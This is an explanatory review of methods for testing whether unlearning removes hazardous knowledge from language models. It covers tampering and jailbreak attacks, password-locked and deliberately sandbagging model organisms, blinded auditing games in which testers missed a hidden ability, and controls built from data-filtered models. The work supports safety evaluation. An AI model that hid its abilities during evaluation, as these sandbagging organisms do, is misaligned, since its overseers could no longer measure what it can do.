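A company that keeps its weights private may care only about prompts, since customers can't fine-tune its model without permission. Casper (2025), a co-author of the main study, argues in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that such a company should still test with fine-tuning, because it gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve. In the main study, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

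The five prompt attacks were well known, so Che and colleagues also used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The rule held less often for the private attack than for the five known ones, even though unfamiliar attacks are the kind the rule is meant to predict.

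It also failed in a smaller experiment on refusals. Fine-tuning beat the standard prompt attacks on eight of nine models, and the exception was a model that its developers had trained to comply with everything. But fine-tuning generally didn't beat Cascade, a commercial attack that uses several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning results are therefore a useful warning about what prompts might do, and are often much higher than those from prompt tests, but they aren't an upper bound.

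Some tampering attacks are better at predicting which models are vulnerable to prompts than at setting a cautious limit. The success of pruning and benign fine-tuning correlated with that of prompt attacks, including the private one. Che and colleagues then predicted the best prompt attack's gain on each model from the gains of up to four other attacks, and tested the predictions on unlearning methods left out of the fitting. Including tampering attacks improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Tampering attacks did not improve predictions of the average prompt attack's gain, because other prompt attacks already predicted it well.

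The predictions carried over poorly to a different test of the same subject, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of dual-use biology. The models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.64 with their scores on WMDP. Che and colleagues tested whether tampering results on WMDP could predict the part of the institute's scores that ordinary WMDP accuracy couldn't. Results from pruning and benign fine-tuning helped somewhat, but those from the adversarial fine-tuning attacks, which had recovered the most knowledge, were only weakly informative.

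## Models whose hidden ability is known

If a model is known to have the suppressed ability, an attack that fails to elicit it is a false negative. Running the attack on such a model is a positive control that shows how strongly a failure on an unlearned model suggests the ability has been removed.

Let d be the share of such models on which the attack recovers the ability, and let p be the probability, before the test, that an unlearned model still has the knowledge. If the attack never succeeds on a model without the knowledge, the probability after a failed attack is

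p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose there is a 50% probability, before the attack, that the model still has the ability. If the attack finds the ability in nine out of ten control models, a failed attack on the tested model lowers that probability to 9%. If it finds the ability in only two out of ten, a failure lowers it to 44%. A tester who has run no positive control doesn't know how often the attack finds a hidden ability, and so can't tell how much a failure should lower the probability.

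The control also has to hide the ability in a relevant way. Li and colleagues' control for GCG could measure d only for refusals, not for scrambled activations.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models to hide an ability. They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary, because that would supply the capability. A capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

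To make a password-locked model, the researchers fine-tuned a capable model to give good answers when a password was present and to imitate a much weaker model when it was absent. The password was an ordinary sentence placed before and after the problem. Most of the training examples without the password contained irrelevant text instead, so that the model would learn to respond only to the real password.

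The score with the password shows what the model can do. A tester who doesn't have the password then tries to raise the other score to that level. Greenblatt and colleagues did this mainly by fine-tuning on correct answers:

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Correct answers needed to recover most of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one |
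| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Few, but recovery stayed incomplete |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

MMLU probably needed more examples because each answer is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorize. Examples for the other tasks are long texts. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, even if the model trains on it many times, so these results support the view that brief fine-tuning can reveal an ability without teaching it.

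Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that is often wrong, raised the locked models' scores above Llama 7B's but often left them far below their own scores with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones. This often worked for code, but it did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so weak at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reinforce. A tester who can't write good answers about a hazardous topic may face both problems.

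Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Deeb and Roger's retraining test depends on the same kind of spread.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are a "poor fit" for testing jailbreaks, because they made no special effort to make the models resist prompts. Some of the locks were fragile enough that, on two of the four tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's answers raised accuracy slightly. If a jailbreak unlocked such a model, this would be weak evidence that the jailbreak would work against a method designed to withstand attack, and the estimate of d would be too high.

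### A blinded test of prompting

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, in which one team hid models' abilities and another looked for them. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. The first team prepared five models, two of which underperformed. Both were versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B under certain conditions. One, Cedar, imitated the smaller model on many tasks unless its input began with a password, while the other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges in which it used tools.

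The searchers first had 160 person-hours to write prompts, read the models' answers and inspect activations, but they could not train the models. They tried worked examples and 16 instructions. Cedar improved less under these prompts than honest models did, and the searchers said it was the only one of the five models they would deploy. They classified one of the five correctly. One prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 8 percentage points, but many prompts had produced gains at least as large in honest models.

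The searchers then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct answer to a task raised its score above the one it reached with its password, which exposed its hidden ability. The searchers ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 36 points.

However, the password raised Oak's score on those challenges by only 13 points, so fine-tuning did more than remove the lock. Fine-tuning also raised one honest model's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, so a gain after fine-tuning doesn't prove that anyone had hidden the ability.

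The searchers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but evaluation scores didn't improve, and most got worse. On the evaluations, Cedar and Oak were giving a weaker model's answers rather than refusing, so there were no refusals for this training to remove. The main contest had only two such models and one team of searchers, so Taylor and colleagues can't estimate how often prompting would miss a hidden ability in general, but Cedar shows that a long and competent search can miss a large one.

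### One ability hidden in several ways

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models and on circuit-broken ones. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. The researchers made the circuit-broken models by adding circuit breaking (RR) to a password lock, so that the model's activations also changed when the password was missing. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, report that prompting and fine-tuning could recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions but steering couldn't, and that only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Testing with multiple-choice questions alone would therefore have overstated how well prompting recovers hidden abilities.

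Le and colleagues found that steering had failed because of the kind of edit it made. They first compared a model's average activations when it was locked and when it was answering honestly. This gave them a direction v, a vector of length 1 that points from the locked state toward the honest one. They then replaced the activations h with

h − (h·v)v + t\*v,

where h·v is the position of h along that direction and t\* is its usual position when the model answers honestly. Ordinary steering pushes the activations by a fixed amount from wherever they are. This edit, which they call reference-grafting, puts them at the honest position.

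The difference matters because the lock releases abruptly. In one small model, the locked position was about −28 and the honest position about +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had covered about 61% of that distance, then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of the distance and recovered 34% of the lost accuracy on average.

The methods ranked very differently once circuit breaking was added. These are the shares of the gap recovered on grade-school science questions:

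| How the ability was hidden | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting the position to zero | Edit in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password lock (eleven models) | 94–101% | 90–103% | 6–101% | 0–1% |
| Password lock with circuit breaking | −11% | At most 19% | At most 19% | At most 19% |

The circuit-broken model still had the ability. With the password, it scored within four percentage points of the original, and removing the weights that circuit breaking had added turned it back into an ordinary password-locked model. Fine-tuning, the most reliable method elsewhere, therefore missed most of the ability when it recovered only 19%. Placing trained embedding vectors in front of the questions recovered at most 2%.

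Che and colleagues' best tampering attack recovered most of the gap from an RR model, but that model had no password lock underneath, so the two results don't conflict. They show that d for the same attack can differ greatly between models, even models suppressed with the same technique.

Le and colleagues also tested a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they compared answer letters, but only 35% when they required coherent text. The RMU models had also given correct letters without fluent answers.

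Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, hid the same ability in each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using four separate methods: a prompt, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking. For the first three methods, an edit at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The edit failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models.

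Their explanation is that the ordinary locks work in two steps. Early layers produce a signal to underperform, and a later layer uses that signal to determine the answer. An edit between these steps can change the answer, but an earlier edit gets overwritten and a later one has no effect. Circuit breaking instead changes the whole state at many layers, which leaves no gap for an edit. Tan and colleagues still restored the ability in all three circuit-broken models by saving the internal data that the password produces and inserting it while the model processed a question without the password.

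This is good evidence that the ability was there, but a real tester wouldn't have the password. The same caution applies to reference-grafting, since Le and colleagues used the password to find the honest position in a password-locked model. When they found it without the password, recovery on hazardous knowledge fell to about 28%. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a more realistic approach, where the tester writes the start of the model's answer. This partly recovers the ability and gives the tester an approximate honest state to work from. It may not help with RMU, since Łucki and colleagues got only gibberish from similar openings.

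### Compliance and competence

Refusals can also hide a model's ability. A jailbreak then has to get the model to answer and leave it able to answer well. The jailbreak tax is how much worse the answers get. To measure it, Nikolić and colleagues needed a model that refused harmless questions with checkable answers. They either told Llama 3.1 70B in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) not to answer mathematics questions or fine-tuned it to refuse them. The model refused 99.6% of grade-school problems with the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning.

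For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's own safety training to produce refusals. They reworded mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, keeping the numbers the same, and the model refused 92.8% of them. The rewording might have made the problems harder, so the researchers also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

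A worked example shows why both measures are needed. Suppose a model originally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and then learns to refuse them all. A jailbreak gets it to answer 90% of them, and half of those answers are right:

| | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers from the original model | 800 |
| Questions answered under the jailbreak | 900 |
| Correct answers under the jailbreak | 450 |
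| Correct answers lost because the model still refused | 100 × 0.80 = 80 |
| Correct answers lost because its answers got worse | 900 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 270 |

The attack success rate is 90%, overall accuracy is 45%, and the jailbreak tax is (80 − 50) / 80, or 37.5%. None of these numbers measures the model's knowledge, all of which remains. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that refusal training had removed almost half of it.

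Now suppose another jailbreak gets the model to answer only 20% of the questions, but 78% of those answers are right. Overall accuracy is 15.6%, but this jailbreak is better evidence that the knowledge is intact, unless the questions the model answers are easier than the rest.

Across eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. Long runs of worked examples got past the system prompt on fewer than 20% of WMDP questions, but largely preserved accuracy. On the reworded mathematics problems, PAIR and a related attack got an answer from Claude more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

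Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, studied the same problem with requests that models really do refuse. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests and scores each reply as

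(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. They compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies. A search for stock refusal phrases overrated the replies by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01.

They then checked whether the jailbreaks made the answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model whose developers had tried to remove its safety training. Dolphin complied without a jailbreak, so a drop in its score had to come from worse answers. They also applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless MMLU questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at getting past refusals in other models tended to reduce the quality of the answers most.

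Anyone testing an unlearned model can run a similar check by asking the original model the same questions with the attack text in front. If its accuracy falls from 70% to 40%, a score of 35% from the unlearned model under the same attack is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Souly and colleagues rated PAIR among the most effective attacks, although it has a heavy jailbreak tax on mathematics. The results probably differ because the tasks are different. A loosely reworded request for harmful advice can still get specific, convincing advice, but changing one number in a mathematics problem changes the answer. Specific, convincing advice can also be false, so a high StrongREJECT score doesn't establish that a model has accurate hazardous knowledge.

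By 2026, jailbreaks reduced the strongest models' accuracy far less than they had before. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five biology benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to think as long as possible. Opus lost only 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that finds text to get past the separate safety filters around a model.

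Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks explains only part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study put the question into a cipher, and the stronger Claude models were better at decoding it, but attacks without ciphers also did much less damage to the stronger models.

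The loss also depended on the type of question. Averaged over all the Claude models, it was 12.0% on WMDP biology, which is mostly recall, and 21.8% on a science test that requires more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current filters, and Zhu and colleagues measured only how the jailbreaks would affect the answers if they got through.

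These results make it harder to attribute a strong model's poor answers under attack to the jailbreak. But most unlearning experiments use models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are much weaker than Haiku 4.5. Complicated prompts may still be partly responsible for these models' low scores.

### How closely these models resemble unlearned ones

Developers trained the password-locked models in these experiments to show their full ability when given a particular text, and nobody tried to erase anything from them. An unlearned model may have no text that restores its ability, even if its weights still hold the knowledge. A high d on password-locked models can therefore make an attack look more reliable than it would be against unlearned models.

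How an ability is hidden seems to matter more for recovering it than its subject does. A direction that Le and colleagues found using grade-school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But a direction taken from a model prompted to answer badly recovered about 0% from a model with a fine-tuned password lock. A good control for RMU should therefore be a model whose knowledge RMU has hidden, rather than one with a password lock on the same biology questions.

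Locks added late in training may also be unusually easy to open. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that learned the task and the lock together from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned the task first and the lock afterward. In the larger experiments, the researchers also trained the models to do the hidden task especially well, which may have made the ability easier to bring out than knowledge picked up in pretraining.

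The resemblance is closer in other respects. Circuit breaking is also used for unlearning, and the circuit-broken models were the ones that withstood most of the attacks. Taylor and colleagues also note that shallow unlearning could accidentally produce hidden underperformance. A developer who tried to remove an ability might then end up with a model much like Cedar.

The best match is Deeb and Roger's birthday model, in which a real unlearning method did not change the layers that had learned the facts. Deeb and Roger attacked the model by retraining it, but a tester could run prompt attacks on a model built the same way and measure d for each attack.

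Testing a model known to have a hidden ability can show only whether the test misses it. To find false alarms, a tester needs models that lack the knowledge, and it is hard to produce them by removing an ability. In the contest, Taylor and colleagues barred honest models that had lost more than five percentage points on any task, because they could not reliably tell whether a model had lost an ability or was hiding it.

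## Models that never learned the material

A model that never saw hazardous biology in training should fail questions about it under any attack that doesn't supply the answers. An attack that seems to succeed on such a model has produced a false alarm. Researchers can build these models by filtering the training data, then use them as negative controls to measure how often an attack produces false alarms.

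Let f be the share of never-taught models on which an attack appears to recover the ability. As before, d is the share of models with a hidden ability on which the attack finds it, and p is the probability, before the test, that an unlearned model still has the knowledge. After a successful attack, that probability becomes

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model still has a harmful capability, and a 90% chance that a jailbreak succeeds if it does. A success raises the probability that the model has the capability to 90% if the jailbreak has a 10% chance of succeeding on a model without it, but only to 53% if that chance is 80%.

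### Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a family of such models from scratch. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens: 500 billion of web text, then 50 billion with a larger share of science and question-answering. The filter has up to three steps:

1. A language model extracts specialist terms from 15,231 hazardous papers in WMDP's forget set. After further checks, 6,178 terms remain.
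2. A program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data, which covers about 92% of the web text.
3. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and rejects those that look hazardous.

The strong filter skips the third step and drops every flagged document, about 8% of the web text and 9% of the later material. The weak filter treats the web text the same way but uses the classifier on the later material, where it drops only 5%. Even with the classifier running on everything, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

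On a mixed set of labeled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The strong filter therefore discards a lot of ordinary science and still lets through a little hazardous material, which can matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filtered model is the best available stand-in for one that never learned the material, but nobody can guarantee that it learned none of it.

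### What an ignorant model scores

These are the filtered models' results without any attack:

| Model | All WMDP biology | 405 "shortcut" questions | Other 868 questions | Without visible options | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

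The filtered models score about 40% on the full benchmark, where random guessing would score 25%. Much of the difference probably comes from cues in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. When they showed three larger models the options without the questions, the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The 405 shortcut questions are the ones that all three models got right from the options alone.

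A filtered model can also reason its way to a narrower set of options on a multiple-choice question. If it knows enough general biology to rule out two of the four options on a question about a virus it has never read about, it will be right half the time by guessing between the other two.

O'Brien and colleagues hid the options to remove both kinds of help. They calculated how likely the model was to write each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most likely one as its choice. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without their options. On the remaining 1,076, the strong-filter model scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing. The test isn't very sensitive, since even the unfiltered model scored only 36.3%, but it suggests that most of the 40% score on the full benchmark doesn't come from hazardous knowledge.

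Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the gap. The filter might also have removed so many exam questions that the models had trouble with the format, so O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both gained only about two points on the 868 questions.

These scores suggest that the earlier attacks may have recovered less knowledge than their results implied. The ELM version of Llama that Che and colleagues raised from 24% to 38% may have regained only its ability to use cues. On an RMU version of Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues recovered 70% of the drop in score caused by unlearning, reaching 53.9% against the original's 64.4%. If a Zephyr that never learned the material would score 40%, the attack still recovered more than half of the part that depends on knowledge: (53.9 − 40) / (64.4 − 40),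 or 57%. This estimate is rough, because Zephyr may be better or worse at using cues than the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Attacks on filtered and circuit-broken models

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking (RR), applied to the unfiltered model with and without latent adversarial training (LAT).

| Test | Which defense did better |
|---|---|
| Plain questions with options | Circuit breaking, slightly |
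| Plain questions without options | Filtering, slightly |
| 16 worked examples before the question | Circuit breaking |
| Universal GCG text | Filtering, on average |
| Universal attack on activations | Circuit breaking with LAT when the options were visible, filtering when they weren't |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers | Filtering, by more than a factor of ten |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Filtering; circuit breaking quickly failed |

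The two defenses looked about equal in the prompt results but differed clearly under fine-tuning. The longest attack trained the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models resisted throughout. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't change their scores at all, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. The researchers think good training data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

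The experiments also produced false alarms. The attack on activations, fitted to 32 held-out questions, was surprisingly effective against the filtered models when the answer options were visible, but not when they were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. In another experiment, they added documents of deliberately false biology to the last stage of training, hoping to make the filtered models less capable, but scores on hazardous biology often rose. False documents can't have taught the models the correct facts, so a higher score after training on biology doesn't always mean they know more.

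Filtering training data works as a control for knowledge, but not for willingness to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked a small chat model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. Prompts containing examples of harmful replies jailbroke it more easily than they did an unfiltered version, perhaps because a model doesn't need rare facts to be toxic or comply with a harmful request.

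### Reading an attack score against the control

An invented example shows how to use a never-taught model. Suppose a tester runs the same attacks on an unlearned model and on a filtered model of the same size, and repeats each search from the beginning on the second model:

| Test | Unlearned model | Never-taught model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 28% | 38% |
| One universal prompt | 45% | 39% |
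| A separate search for every question | 91% | 89% |
| Fine-tuning tokens needed to reach 60% | 1 million | 80 million |

The universal prompt raised the unlearned model's score by 17 points, from 28% to 45%. A model that never learned the material scores 39% under the same attack, so only six of those points are evidence of knowledge. If the original model scores 67% under attack, the unlearned model has (45 − 39) / (67 − 39), or 21%, of the original's lead over the model that never learned the material. Without this comparison, the attack would appear to close 17/37, or 46%, of the gap between the unlearned model and an original model that scores 65% without the attack.

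The separate searches produced by far the highest score, but they provide almost no evidence that the unlearned model retained the material, because they worked nearly as well on a model that had never learned it. *REBEL* does not include this comparison. The fine-tuning result is the most informative in the table, because the unlearned model needed one eightieth as much training as the model that had never learned the material.

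If unlearning had removed the knowledge, universal prompts would improve the unlearned model's performance no more than the filtered model's, and relearning would be about as slow as learning the material for the first time. The main obstacle to this comparison is cost, because the developer has to pretrain a second model. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for all their pretraining runs, and their models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

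### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if a user provides it in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that unlearning is therefore not enough to control what a model does. They define "ununlearning" as using the prompt to give a model knowledge it has lost or never had.

Their argument distinguishes basic facts from concepts built out of them. In their example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognize zebras, so a user can describe a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask about it. In symbols, if M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and x a question about tigers,

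M′(description + x) ≈ M(x).

Removing "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model could then no longer reason about zebras. The same problem arises in chemistry, where a developer may want a model to help with school essays but not with explosives. Unlearning can at best match a model that never saw the forbidden concept, and even that model can learn the concept from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what users send and what the model writes.

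They argue this without an experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues later tested the idea. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, then asked models the questions with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit-broken models, filtered or not, resisted using it, which is a practical reason to combine the two defenses. But no model resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

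These results are consistent with the knowledge being absent from the weights, because the prompt contained the answers. But they limit how much protection that absence provides, since someone who supplies the right document, or uses a model that can search the web, may get the same help as from a model that knew the facts all along. It is less clear how much this adds to the danger. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the document through a search tool could also read it without the model. The model would then contribute by explaining the document or combining it with others, which a test of recall doesn't measure.

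### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Filtering requires labels for an entire training set. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get a similar result with fewer labels. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher.

One experiment shows how little a model's outputs can reveal about its weights. Researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two gave almost identical probabilities. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to copy the English-only model,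 learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

No test based only on outputs for ordinary text could have told these models apart. An unusual prompt might have done so, because Lee and colleagues matched the models only on ordinary English and Korean, but they attacked the models by retraining them and didn't try jailbreaks.

A later experiment used an unlearned model as the teacher instead of the English-only one, because a developer can produce an unlearned model without filtering the training data. Students that started from random weights again relearned the forbidden material much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Students resisted relearning less when the unlearning had worked badly, as with an RMU teacher that still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right in an arithmetic test,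 compared with 1.3% for a better teacher.

Training a student from random weights costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

where θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, β sets the amount of noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger α makes relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting on the small models, UNDO was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computing.

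The results for hazardous knowledge are weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP biology and cybersecurity but lowered the MMLU score by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 0.015% as much text as the original training.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A developer can also direct the hazardous knowledge into one part of the network during training and delete that part afterward. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced this approach. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined it into a method called SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking), which reserves a few weights in every layer for the forbidden subject:

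1. On text labeled as forbidden, training updates only the reserved weights.
2. On text labeled as harmless, training switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. On unlabeled text, training updates everything as usual.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method's main advantage is that it still works when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weights specialize in a subject, unlabeled text on that subject tends to update them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a small bilingual model after leaving 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The resulting model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million tokens of it. Filtering would have missed the unlabeled text, so the model would have trained on all 144 million tokens.

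*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, which used GCG as its test, takes a similar approach. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. New hazardous knowledge goes only into removable experts. The original experts train only on general text, so the hazardous knowledge they already have should decay. Confirming this would require attacking the model after the removable experts are deleted, because any hazardous knowledge left in the original experts would survive the deletion.

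Shilov and colleagues expect their models to use knowledge supplied in the prompt as readily as filtered models do. Their largest model has only 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful WMDP score, so they measured how well it predicts biology text.

### How far relearning speed can be trusted

Most of these studies, like *DETER*, count how much forbidden text a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. Here are two sets of results, in millions of tokens:

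| How the developer withheld the subject | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | *DETER*: medicine, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 85 (weak filter), 92 (strict filter) | 0.10 |
| Filtering single tokens | Not tested | 0.23 |
| RMU | 13 | 0.15 (on top of filtering) |
| Removable weights | 92 | Not tested |
| Suppression during pretraining | Not tested | 2.09 |

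In the first column, the RMU model relearned about seven times as fast as the strictly filtered model, while the model with removable weights relearned about as fast as the filtered one. One would expect this if RMU had left the knowledge in place and deleting the weights had removed it. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap with medical text. Their largest RMU model, with 1.8 billion parameters, needed 13 times fewer tokens to relearn the material than a model trained with the medical tokens taken out. That filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

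The two columns differ by a factor of almost a thousand for filtered documents, so a token count is hard to interpret without a control from the same study. The count also doesn't measure knowledge directly. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had seen roughly a billion tokens of strongly medical text, yet the filtered model caught up after 100,000. The filtered model can hardly have learned all that medicine from so little text, and it probably learned how medical papers are written, which is enough to predict them better.

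*DETER* also shows that a model can be slower to relearn a subject than a model that was never trained on it. Its suppression method trains on filtered data and, every 50 steps, takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents that the filter removed. The resulting model needed 20 times as much retraining as a model trained only on the filtered data. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

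The speed of relearning can change even when the model's knowledge and behavior don't. Doubling one matrix of weights and halving another that multiplies it leaves their product the same but changes how far each training step moves the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which two of the models from *Deep Ignorance* were given a rescaling of this general kind and then fine-tuned on 1,172 examples. Rescaling raised the strong-filter model's final accuracy by 8.7 points and lowered the unfiltered model's by 17.3. An attacker could undo the rescaling or choose different training settings, so the unfiltered model was no safer. A tester who used only one setting could have mistaken that model's slower relearning for missing knowledge.

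## How developers and government institutes test in practice

Most of the experiments so far tested whether an ability had been removed from a model's weights. The developers of the most capable commercial models generally don't claim that it has. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Any hazardous knowledge in Mythos is therefore also in Fable's weights.

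Testers want to know what a model could do without safeguards, and whether an attacker can get past the safeguards on the service that customers use. They still test the safeguards mainly with jailbreaks, but they now prefer to measure the model's full ability on versions without safeguards.

### Models without refusals

A jailbreak is an unreliable way to measure ability because it may fail to get an answer or may make the answer worse. Developers can avoid both problems by testing a helpful-only model, a version that tries to help with every request, including harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September versions, reports several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals would have lowered the scores on many of the biology tests.

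The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, on which experts average 0.22. Anthropic also had experts develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic isn't certain that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training produce a known weapon, but applies safeguards as if it could.

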